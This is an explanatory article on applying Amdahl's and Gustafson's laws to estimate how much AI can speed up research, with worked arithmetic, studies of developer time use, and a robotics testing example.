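# Amdahl's law and the limits on how much AI can speed up research

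## The arithmetic of speeding up part of a project

Amdahl's law is a rule for calculating how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it becomes faster. Speeding up one part can save no more than the time that part took. Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes, used this reasoning in 1967 in a dispute about computers with many processors. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to research projects, because AI shortens some tasks, such as reading papers or writing code, far more than others, such as running a clinical trial.

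Suppose a job takes ten days. Eight of those days go to the elastic part, the work that AI can shorten. The other two go to the inelastic part, work that AI barely shortens, such as a physical test. If AI makes the elastic part four times as fast, the eight days become two and the whole job takes four days, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. If AI makes the elastic part 100 times as fast, the job still takes a little over two days, an overall speedup of about 4.8. Even if the elastic part took no time, the two inelastic days would remain, so AI can't make this job more than 5 times as fast unless it also shortens those two days.

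| Speedup of the elastic part | Elastic days | Inelastic days | Total days | Overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no AI) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| no limit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Most of the time saved comes from the initial speedup. A fourfold speedup from AI saves six days, and increasing it to a hundredfold saves less than two more.

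### Deriving the formula

Let T be the duration of the job before AI, and let p be the time share of the elastic part, meaning the fraction of T that it took. The elastic part then took pT and the inelastic part took (1−p)T. AI divides the duration of the elastic part by s, the part speedup, and leaves the rest alone, so the new duration is (1−p)T + pT/s. The overall speedup S is the old duration divided by the new one:

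S = T / ((1−p)T + pT/s)

T appears in every term and cancels:

S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. For the ten-day job p is 0.8, and with s = 4 the denominator is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the speedup is 2.5. The speedup does not depend on T, so a ten-year programme with the same p and s would get the same speedup.

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero while 1−p stays the same. S therefore approaches a ceiling of 1/(1−p) but never exceeds it.

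Small values of p make for low ceilings. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, works through a case in which AI speeds up 40% of scientific work by a factor of 90. The whole gets about 1.65 times as fast, and the ceiling is only 1.67, so a better AI system would add almost nothing. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. A hundredfold speedup there cuts the project's length by less than 5%. Both shares are illustrations rather than measurements. (Percentages cause some confusion here. A job that gets 1.65 times as fast is 65% faster, but it takes only about 40% less time.)

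### Jobs with more than two parts

Most projects have several kinds of work, and AI helps with each to a different degree. Let part i take a fraction fᵢ of the time before AI, with the fractions adding up to 1, and let AI speed that part up by sᵢ. Part i now takes fᵢ/sᵢ of the original duration. Adding these up and dividing the old duration by the new one gives

S = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

The two-part law is the case in which one part has share p and speedup s, and the other has share 1−p and speedup 1.

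*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) modelled speedups of about 100 times for mainly cognitive tasks, such as reviewing literature and analysing data, and about 25 times for mainly physical ones, such as carrying out experiments with robots. If each kind takes half of a project, the new duration is 0.5/100 + 0.5/25 = 0.025 of the old one, an overall speedup of 40. The plain average of 100 and 25 is 62.5, which overstates the speedup. If 5% of the project is instead a required wait that can't be shortened, and the two kinds of task share the remainder equally, the new duration is 0.05 + 0.475/100 + 0.475/25 = 0.07375 of the old one, and the overall speedup falls to about 13.6.

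| Part | Share of time before AI | Part speedup | Time left, as % of the original project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive tasks | 47.5% | 100 | 0.5% |
| Physical tasks | 47.5% | 25 | 1.9% |
| Required wait | 5% | 1 | 5.0% |
| Whole project | 100% | 13.6 overall | 7.4% |

The wait took up only a twentieth of the original project, but it lowers the overall speedup from 40 to 13.6 and accounts for about two-thirds of the time the project now takes. Doubling the cognitive speedup to 200 would raise the overall speedup only to 14.0, while halving the wait would raise it to 20.5.

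Each term in the sum is a part's share of the time divided by that part's speedup. A large speedup makes the term tiny, so increasing that speedup further saves little time. Terms with small speedups keep nearly their full size. S is the harmonic mean of the parts' speedups, weighted by time share, and a harmonic mean is much closer to the low values than an ordinary average is.

### Amdahl's argument in 1967

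In the 1960s some computer designers hoped to gain speed by connecting many processors, while Amdahl defended the single fast processor. His 1967 conference paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, reported that "data management housekeeping" made up 40% of the instructions executed in production runs, a figure that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, meaning that a computer had to do it one step after another and extra processors would not help. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the 40% to 20%, but that cutting it to a third, about 13.3%, was highly improbable. He put the limit on throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. The ceiling formula gives much the same range, since 1/0.20 is 5 and 1/0.133 is 7.5.

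Sources disagree about who wrote the formula down. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, credits it to Amdahl's successors, and the editors who reprinted Amdahl (1967) forty years later noted that the paper contains no equations. But Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recalled showing a formula in the talk. It estimated the speed of the ILLIAC IV, a proposed machine in which one instruction unit would drive 16 arithmetic units, by dividing the whole workload by the sequential share plus one-sixteenth of the parallel share. He never published the slides. A colleague's memoir, HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), also places the formula on them, and credits Willis Ware with printing it in a RAND report three years after the talk under the name "Amdahl's law". So others seem to have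 published and named a formula that Amdahl had already shown. He regarded it as an upper limit for one type of machine under the operating systems of the day, and later writers extended it to other kinds of work.

### Gustafson's reply in 1988

John Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had a machine with 1,024 processors. On that machine, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 91 if 1% of the work is sequential, and 24 if 4% is. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on three physics simulations. He gave their sequential shares as 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law would allow only about 110 to 200.

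The explanation is that Gustafson's group had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. People who get a faster computer, he argued, seldom run the same problem in less time. They use a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before. He therefore held the running time fixed and let the amount of work grow. Let q be the share of time that goes on the elastic part after the speedup. Without the speedup, the same work would have taken (1−q) + qs times as long, and this is Gustafson's law:

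Scaled speedup = (1−q) + qs

Suppose a team with AI still spends ten days on a project, two on inelastic work and eight on elastic work that now goes four times as fast. In those ten days it does what would have taken 2 + (8 × 4) = 34 days without AI, a scaled speedup of 3.4. With a part speedup of 100, the scaled speedup is about 80. The scaled speedup increases linearly with the part speedup, s, and has no upper limit.

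Amdahl's law measures how much sooner a given job ends, and Gustafson's measures how much more work fits into a given time. They seem to conflict only because p is a share of the total time before the speedup and q is a share of the total time after it. The 0.4 to 0.8% at Sandia must be shares of the time after the speedup, since Gustafson's formula turns them into speedups of about 1,016 to 1,020, close to what his group measured. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* argues that Gustafson claimed to have found an exception because he confused the two shares, and it treats the two laws as one law in two formulations. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, gives the conversion between the shares, which in the symbols used here is p = qs/((1−q) + qs). In the ten-day example, q = 0.8 and s = 4 give p = 32/34, or 94%, and Amdahl's law with that p also gives a speedup of 3.4.

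Gustafson's result depends on the inelastic part staying the same size while the work grows. That was roughly true at Sandia, where loading a program took no longer for a fine grid than for a coarse one. In research it is often false. If a team uses AI to produce more designs and each design needs its own two-day test, every design takes two days of elastic work and two of testing. The team then gets 2.5 times as much done in ten days as before, which is the same speedup that Amdahl's law gives. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes a similar argument about human judgement. People must specify what they want from an AI agent and check what it produces, and a task twice as large takes roughly twice as much of that effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption of the model. Gustafson's law suits projects in which one slow step can serve any amount of fast work,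 as when researchers analyse the data from a single trial in many more ways.

### Assumptions carried over to research

Using Amdahl's law to estimate how long a research project will take requires four assumptions. One is that the team does the same project with AI as it would have done without it. A team that spends the time it saves on trying extra ideas may finish no earlier, and the law doesn't measure the value of those ideas.

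Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen one after another, so their durations add up. If the eight elastic days and two inelastic days in the example had run side by side, the job would have taken eight days before AI. A fourfold speedup of the elastic work would cut that to two days. Speeding it up further would not help, because the inelastic work would still take two days, so the ceiling would be 4 rather than 5. Amdahl considered a similar arrangement in 1967. He estimated that if a separate processor did the housekeeping, the rest of the problem could make use of a processor at most three to four times as fast as the housekeeping processor.

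The law also assumes that we know what share of the time each part of the work takes. Végh holds that the law applies to any partly parallelizable activity, in computing or elsewhere, and calls it a common misconception to use the proportion of instructions instead of time. Amdahl's own 40% was a count of instructions. The same mistake in research would be to count tasks. If AI can do nine of the ten tasks in a project, p may still be small, because the tenth task may take most of the time. If someone has already measured S and s, we can calculate p from them, as Végh shows: p = (s/(s−1)) × ((S−1)/S). For S = 2.5 and s = 4, this gives back 0.8.

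Last, the inelastic part must take as long as it did before, but it could grow or shrink. It can grow because using a faster method creates extra work. Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983) added a term for the effort of coordinating processors to the formula, and found that the speedup falls beyond some number of processors. In the ten-day job, one extra day of checking what the AI produced would cut the speedup at s = 100 from 4.8 to about 3.2. The inelastic part can also shrink, if AI helps researchers plan fewer or better tests, or if the people it frees move to the slow work. Duraisamy calls his own calculation simplistic because it leaves such changes out. Amdahl himself conceded that computer designers had got past each bottleneck in turn, though he thought it hard to foresee how. The ceiling holds only as long as the inelastic part takes the same time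 as it does now.

### What makes research work elastic or inelastic

Work is elastic when its pace depends on how fast someone can read, reason, write or calculate. Literature review is an example, because an AI system reads a paper faster than a person does, and many copies can read different papers at once. The biomedical paper cites one report of knowledge synthesis at 100 times the usual speed.

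A clinical trial is inelastic because doctors have to give the drug to patients and wait to see what happens, and the length of the wait depends on the disease and the patients' bodies. In Liang's example, an AI system designs a perfect drug candidate in seconds, but the trials still take years.

The speedup also depends on how far people can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra research effort helps only as far as current tools let people split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. A thousand AI agents are of little use when each step needs the result of the one before. Better tools can raise this limit, so work that gains little from extra effort today may gain more in a few years. Epoch AI gives the example of software for coordinating teams of agents.

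Some physical work can also be sped up, as the modelled 25-fold speedup for laboratory tasks indicates. Automated laboratories run day and night and carry out many experiments in parallel. But a single experiment usually includes both work that can be sped up and work that can't. A robot can prepare a hundred cell cultures in the time a technician needs for a few, but each culture still takes as many days to grow.

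## Dividing a project and measuring the time shares

### Choosing what to speed up

To apply Amdahl's law, we need a time share, which depends on what we want to speed up: a task, a person's work, a project or a whole field. Suppose an AI system writes a program in a quarter of the time a programmer would need, which is a speedup of 4 for that task. If such tasks take up 30% of the programmer's week, the week's work goes 1/(0.7 + 0.3/4) = 1.29 times as fast. The project may gain less, or nothing if everyone is waiting for a factory to deliver a part. A field's progress depends on many projects, some of which can't start until others have results.

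A figure for one of these may not hold for another. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give a researcher uplift of more than 2, meaning that researchers get more than twice as much done in an hour. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

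An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the same reasoning to companies. Faster programming doesn't achieve much if the marketing department isn't ready to sell the product.

### Finding the critical path

For a project, the procedure is:

1. Decide where the project starts and ends.
2. List the steps, and note which ones must finish before each step can start.
3. Add up the durations along every chain of dependent steps. The longest chain is the critical path, and it sets the finishing date.
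4. Record how much elapsed time each step on the critical path took before AI, including any waiting.
5. Estimate how much faster AI makes each of these steps, and add any new work that AI creates.

Here is an invented project with one person on each step:

| Step | Can start after | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | – | 2 weeks |
| Coding | Design | 6 weeks |
| Hardware build | Design | 8 weeks |
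| Joint testing | Coding and hardware build | 4 weeks |

The critical path goes through design, hardware build and joint testing, and takes 14 weeks. Coding happens during the hardware build and finishes two weeks before it. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the programmer finishes in three days, but the project still takes 14 weeks.

Measuring the shares in staff hours gives a different result. Coding takes six of the 20 person-weeks spent on the four steps, or 30%, so with p = 0.3 and s = 10, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.37. That is a fair estimate of the labour saved, but the project still finishes on the same date.

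The critical path can also change during the calculation. If a new supplier cuts the hardware build to three weeks, coding becomes the slower of the two and the project takes 12 weeks. Now the tenfold speedup of coding does help, shortening the project to nine weeks. Speeding up coding even more wouldn't shorten it further, because the hardware still takes three weeks. So we have to find the critical path again whenever a step gets much faster.

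Waiting is easy to leave out of the list because nobody is working on it. In *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, Bradac, Perry and Votta used log books and personal diaries to reconstruct how the lead engineer on a product feature with both hardware and software spent 30 months. Coding took up 8.5% of the weekdays, and the engineer was stuck on a third of those days. If the engineer's time determined the finishing date, removing all the coding would have made the project only 1.09 times as fast.

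Bradac and colleagues counted about 60% of the time as waiting, which is too high for our purposes. Two-thirds of that fell into a catch-all category that included holidays, training and other assignments. Waits for something specific, such as a review, an expert or a laboratory, came to about 20%, and reviews alone made up 9%. Waits were common at the beginning and end of the project and rarer in the middle, during coding, although a re-analysis by Rainer put most of the waiting at the beginning. Measuring only the coding phase would therefore overestimate how elastic the project was. The data came from one engineer's record, partly reconstructed afterward, so the percentages don't carry over to other projects.

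The same group then asked 13 developers to keep a daily diary for a year. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, found that the developers worked on a given project only 40% of the time, so each project took about 2.5 times as long as the work it required. They spent the rest of the time waiting or doing other work. Most of them had two projects at once, so they could be busy all week even though each project sat idle for much of it.

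### How developers divide their time

Writers on software often claim that coding is only 20–30% of a developer's job. O'Reilly's essay puts it at about 20% and concludes that perfect, instant code would give a 20% speedup. By Amdahl's law, the job would take 20% less time and so be 1.25 times as fast. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the 20% includes debugging.

Several studies have measured how software developers divide their time. In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues used monitoring software to log 220 working days of 20 developers at four companies. In *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 self-reports from developers at Microsoft. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024.

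| Study | What it counted | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perry and colleagues | Coding on one development, out of all elapsed time | About 20% (half of 40%) |
| Meyer and colleagues, monitoring | Reading, editing and navigating code | 21% |
| Microsoft Research, self-reports | Writing code | 66 minutes on a bad day and 96 on a good one, or 14–20% of eight hours |
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding new features | About 11% |

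*Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reports a share of 18–20% for developers during the pandemic, close to the 17% that an earlier study found for a typical workday.

Writing code seems to take between a tenth and a fifth of a developer's time, which is at or below the bottom of the popular range of 20–30%. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, adding debugging (9%) and code review (5%) brings the total to about 25%. Wider definitions give much higher shares. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys by IDC and Atlassian that put coding at 16%, and one by JetBrains that puts it above 60% by including work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). A field study cited in *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) found that developers spent 58% of their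 time understanding programs.

The popular range may also mix up different quantities. Interviewing Watts Humphrey on InformIT, the software engineer Grady Booch guessed that a "code warrior" spends at best 20 to 30 percent of calendar time on project tasks. Humphrey had found that engineers spent between 3 and 12 hours of a 40-hour week on them. Both figures cover all project work, of which coding is one part.

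None of the methods is very exact. The monitoring software couldn't classify the 12% of time that developers spent on remote computers, so coding could have taken anything from 21% to 33%. It also missed meetings that nobody reported. Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. Self-reports can be far off for a single day. To test the diaries, Perry and colleagues had a researcher sit with some of the developers. One developer's diary had a single entry, high-level design, for the whole working day, but the observer recorded 13 activities and only about five hours of design.

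For Amdahl's law, coding should be defined as whatever work the AI system speeds up. A tool that only completes lines of code affects the time a developer spends typing them. If that is perhaps 11% of the week, p is 0.11 and the ceiling on the overall speedup is 1.12. An agent might also read the codebase, write the change, test it and fix the bugs. If that work takes 60% of the same week, p is 0.6 and the ceiling is 2.5.

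### Shares measured after AI arrived

To apply Amdahl's law, we need to know what share of the time each part of a project took before AI, but many of the figures we can collect today come from people who already use it. Even the 11% from Kumar and colleagues may have this problem, since their survey also asked developers how often they used AI tools.

Suppose coding takes 20% of a team's time now that AI has made it ten times as fast. By Gustafson's law, the overall speedup is 0.8 + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8. Before AI, coding took 2/2.8 of the team's time, or 71%. If we mistake the 20% for the share before AI, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1/(0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22.

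METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a similar example. A researcher spends four hours coding with an AI agent and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes the coding 4 times as fast, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without it, so the overall speedup is 20/8 = 2.5. Treating coding as half of the working time before AI would give a speedup of only 1.6.

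We can convert a share measured after AI arrived into the share before, but then errors in the part speedup matter more. Suppose we thought AI made the team's coding 10 times as fast, and the true figure is 5. If we measured the 71% before AI arrived, correcting the error lowers our estimate of the overall speedup from 2.8 to 2.3. If we measured the 20% afterwards, it lowers the estimate from 2.8 to 1.8. Even a rough record of how people spent their time before AI is therefore worth having.

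Such records are harder to find for AI researchers than for software developers. METR's analysis gives the hours that seven of its technical staff spent using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on days when they used it. The hours ranged from 1.3 to 11.3, with a median of 3.2. Because these hours date from after the staff began using AI, we can infer little from them about how long the same people used to spend on coding.

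### Work that people do only because it is cheap

Converting later shares to earlier ones assumes that people would have done the same work without AI, but often they wouldn't have. A researcher who can get an interactive chart in five minutes with AI may ask for ten, but would have made only one by hand, or none. Counting the hours that all ten would have taken by hand greatly overstates the time saved, because most of them would never have been made.

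METR's analysis shows how large this effect can be. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng wanted to see whether transcripts of coding sessions could replace controlled experiments, which are becoming more expensive as people grow reluctant to work without AI. She collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the seven staff members, all from January 2026. For each person and day, she estimated how long the work would have taken without AI and divided that by the time the person spent on it with AI.

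To estimate the time with AI, Deng split the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents. To estimate the time without AI, she had one language model summarise each session and a second estimate how long an experienced software engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the successful output. She instructed the second model to leave out failed and abandoned work, and time spent setting up the agents.

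The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. One person, who ran more than two agents at once on average, had a factor of 11.6. The other six, who mostly ran one at a time, had factors between 2.1 and 6.3. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became.

One staff member looked at eight of the code changes and judged that 3.5 of them were optional, meaning they would not have happened without AI. These optional changes accounted for 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose a person spends 10 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The apparent speedup is 4. If 47% of the work was optional, the person would have spent only about 21 hours without AI, and the speedup is 2.1. This calculation treats the optional work as worthless, so the true figure is probably between 2.1 and 4. The largest saving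 Deng examined was a factor of 196, for a session with two human messages in which the agent evaluated 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a human 13 hours, but few people would probably have spent that long on it.

The judge's estimates also tended to be high. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates, and on average the two were within a factor of two or three, but the judge's were usually longer. It counted a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it based its estimates on a general software engineer, although the actual staff were specialists in their tasks. When several staff members estimated their own speedup at the end of the day, each gave a lower figure than the judge's.

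Finally, the transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give the agent. The rest of the day, including meetings, went no faster. Deng notes that someone who gained even more from AI on other tasks could exceed the bound, though she doubts this applied to her colleagues.

The method also leaves out time a project spends waiting, because it measures only how long a person paid attention to the agents. An agent may work for an hour or more without a message from anyone. The person can do something else in that hour, but a project that needs the result has to wait. The windows also miss any long stretch in which someone reads the agent's output without typing, which makes the factor too high, and they count a full ten minutes for a single short message, which makes it too low.

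Epoch AI faced the same problem when it used language models to estimate how long engineers without AI would have needed to write a body of code. It calls its result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

### Checking the output

AI also creates work. Somebody has to read what the system produced, test it and correct it. Let c be this added time, as a fraction of the project's original duration. The overall speedup becomes

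S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s + c)

With p = 0.5 and s = 5, the speedup without checking is 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67. If checking adds 10% of the original duration, the speedup falls to 1/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.43. The maximum speedup also falls, from 2 to 1.67, so an infinitely fast AI system that needed this much checking would speed up the project no more than a system with s = 5 that needed none. With s = 5, checking that took 40% of the original duration would cancel the time saved.

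We should count checking only once. If someone measured s from the first request to the finished, accepted result, it already includes the checking, and c should be zero. Only checking on the critical path delays the finishing date, so tests that run overnight may add no delay. Review by a busy colleague can add more than the hours the review takes, because the work has to wait its turn. The engineer in the 30-month diary already spent 9% of the time waiting for reviews, and a team that produces more code without adding reviewers could face longer queues.

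### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* tries to explain which human work will remain as agents improve. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants in most of them, and a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, meaning that it can't. The person has to specify those. The person also has to check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces that an agent can handle, and Liang assumes that each of these takes a constant amount of effort per decision. Total human effort is then

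H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. A better agent lowers these costs, but human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four terms reach zero.

Liang simulated this with made-up values, leaving out the effort of decomposing. In the simulation, specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two.

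| Simulated case | Novel decisions | Human effort per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.84 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.99 |
| Medium novelty, better agent | 30% | 0.36 |

In the medium case, the values Liang chose imply 0.30 units of effort for specifying, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correcting mistakes. The better agent makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself, so correcting falls to about 0.04, while specifying stays at 0.30. If a person working alone spends one unit per decision, as Liang's discussion implies, even a perfect agent could reduce the effort only to 0.30, which is at most a factor of 3.3. The fraction ν corresponds to 1−p in Amdahl's law. In the high-novelty case, using the agent takes twice as much effort as working alone.

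The model helps in deciding which steps to list as inelastic. Under the model, fixing bugs in code with good tests should need little human time, because the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. A new algorithm with a test suite still needs someone to say what it should do. Frontier research and product strategy are the hardest cases, because a person has to both set the aim and judge the result.

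It is weaker as a prediction, because Liang gives no measurement of ν for a real project and lists several ways in which the model's assumptions could fail. One high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions. Automatic tests or proofs might replace human checking. An agent might learn what the person wants as the task goes on, so that novel decisions become rarer and human effort grows much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this last possibility the most likely way the model could be wrong, but says that agents in March 2026 could not yet learn in this way.

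The share ν also depends on the agent. A decision is novel only if a particular agent can't predict it, so a better agent lowers ν and raises the ceiling above the one calculated from today's ν. And because the model counts human effort, using it to estimate when a project will finish would also require knowing how much of that effort falls on the critical path.

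## Worked example: coding and hardware testing in robotics

Suppose a team is programming a robot arm to plug connectors into circuit boards. The team repeatedly changes the control program and runs the arm many times to see how often it succeeds. Without AI, the project would take 100 days, with 60 spent on coding and 40 on testing the real arm. We chose these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and we assume that coding and testing never overlap.

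If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 6 days instead of 60. The testing still takes 40 days, so the project takes 46 days and the overall speedup is 2.17. Coding 100 times as fast cuts the total only to 40.6 days, a speedup of 2.46, and the limit is 2.5 however fast the coding gets. If coding instead takes 40 days and testing takes 60, the tenfold coding speedup gives an overall speedup of 1.56, and the limit is 1.67.

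| Speedup of coding | 60 days coding, 40 testing | 40 days coding, 60 testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no AI) | 100 days, speedup 1 | 100 days, speedup 1 |
| 10 | 46 days, 2.17 | 64 days, 1.56 |
| 100 | 40.6 days, 2.46 | 60.4 days, 1.66 |
| no limit | 40 days, 2.5 | 60 days, 1.67 |

In the 60/40 project with tenfold faster coding, testing takes up 40 of the 46 days. Speeding up the coding another tenfold would save 5.4 days. The team could save about as much by shortening the tests by a seventh.

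### How realistic the assumptions are

Nobody seems to have published measured time shares for a whole robotics project, so the true split could be far from 60/40 in either direction. Real projects also have more than two parts. Besides coding and testing, SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* lists designing the hardware, keeping it running, collecting data and training models. To collect data, a person often steers the robot by remote control to produce examples for it to learn from. This happens in real time, so it belongs in the inelastic part.

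According to the same essay, it takes days or weeks to get a result on real robots from a new version of a model, because someone has to run each attempt and then reset the scene. The essay's two writers founded a company that is building a fleet of robots for other teams to use, so they have an interest in stressing this delay.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the split. The researchers had a coding agent operate a real robot arm. At first the agent worked out each action as it went along, but later it had written a program that did the whole task unaided. In one task the arm opened an air fryer drawer, put a banana in and closed it, and in the other it built a block tower. The researchers timed the robot's moving and looking separately from the computation.

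| Task | Source of the actions | Computation | Robot time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air fryer | Agent | 72.3 min | 2.9 min | 75.2 min |
| Air fryer | Program | 18 s | 2.5 min | 2.8 min |
| Tower | Agent, six blocks | 17.2 min | 9.3 min | 26.5 min |
| Tower | Program, seven blocks | 10 s | 10.9 min | 11.1 min |

The computation became more than 100 times as fast in both tasks. The whole air fryer task became 27 times as fast, but the tower task only 2.4 times. Robot time made up 4% of the first air fryer run and 35% of the first tower run, which limits the speedups to about 26 and 2.8 times if robot time stays the same. The air fryer task slightly exceeded its limit because the arm also needed less time. These shares come from minutes spent on single tasks, and the agent's air fryer time includes some trial and error, so we can't apply them to a 100-day project. But they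 show that the inelastic share can differ ninefold between two tasks on the same arm.

There is better evidence for the tenfold speedup of coding, at least for short tasks. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave them a day to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed an incorrect claim online and gave up on the easiest method.

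In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same tasks without human help. Four of these tasks had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 finished them in under 10 minutes, 19 times as fast as the better team. Both teams were small and made up of beginners, and roboticists would have been quicker than either team.

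Opus 4.7 still couldn't write a program that fetched the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back, and a researcher with more robotics experience had to write a working program. So even a pure programming step can belong in the inelastic part if AI fails at it and a person has to do it at the old speed.

### Changing the testing

Testing time stays at 40 days only if the team keeps testing the same way. The team could move some tests into a simulator, run tests on several robots at once, or reach a working program in fewer rounds. The table shows the effect of each change separately on the project when coding is ten times faster.

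| Change | Coding | Testing | Total | Overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.17 |
| Half the tests in a simulator that is ten times as fast | 6 days | 20 + 2 days | 28 days | 3.57 |
| Three-quarters of the testing on three rigs at once | 6 days | 10 + 10 days | 26 days | 3.85 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 days | 20 days | 23 days | 4.35 |

Each of these saves at least 18 days, over three times what a further tenfold speedup of coding would save, but a team may not be able to achieve them.

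### Moving tests into simulation

A simulator calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move, and what the cameras would see. It never wears out, and a team can reset it instantly. But a policy, the program or trained model that controls the robot, may work in simulation and fail on the real machine. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Friction, contact and collisions are hard to calculate accurately. Real sensors are noisy and lag behind events, and real lighting and textures look different from simulated ones. Cloth and liquids are especially difficult to simulate.

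In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran into this gap when they gave three coding agents Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, describes many projects that have overcome such gaps, for instance by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. The survey still counts the gap among the most pressing problems in robotics.

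How many real tests can simulation replace? Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried to estimate a policy's real success rate mostly from simulation. They tested a small number of scenes both ways and used the difference to correct the simulated results:

Estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

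Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 40 scenes that the team also tests on the real robot, its success rate is 10 percentage points lower than in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 70%. But that correction is based on only 40 real trials. If the simulator's error varies from scene to scene, the correction is uncertain, and running thousands more simulations won't reduce that uncertainty.

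With this method, the researchers needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get a similarly precise estimate. They also describe a case in which the gap was so large that simulation didn't help at all. In our project, a 20–25% reduction would cut real testing from 40 days to between 30 and 32. Even if the simulations took no time, the overall speedup would be 2.6 to 2.8, well below 3.57.

Simulation seems to do better when a team only needs to know which of several policies is best. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network as the simulator, predicting what the cameras would see after each action. The simulator's ranking of eight policies closely matched their ranking on real robots, and the comparison took 100 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four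 tasks.

These results are most useful when the policies differ a lot. Zhou and colleagues found that an established simulator lowered some policies' scores more than others', so its rankings didn't always match the real ones. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can mislead a team that keeps adjusting a policy to raise its simulated score. A team might therefore use simulation to discard bad versions early on and need the real arm more towards the end, when each change makes only a small improvement.

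Simulation can also be slow. Huang and colleagues studied an agent doing simulated household tasks, including loading a car. In that task, the agent's computation fell from 123 minutes to 4 as it turned its decisions into code, but running the simulator still took more than an hour per attempt. If the simulator in our project were only twice as fast as the real arm, moving half the tests into it would give an overall speedup of 2.78. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* suggests that automated researchers could design better simulated environments, so AI might help here.

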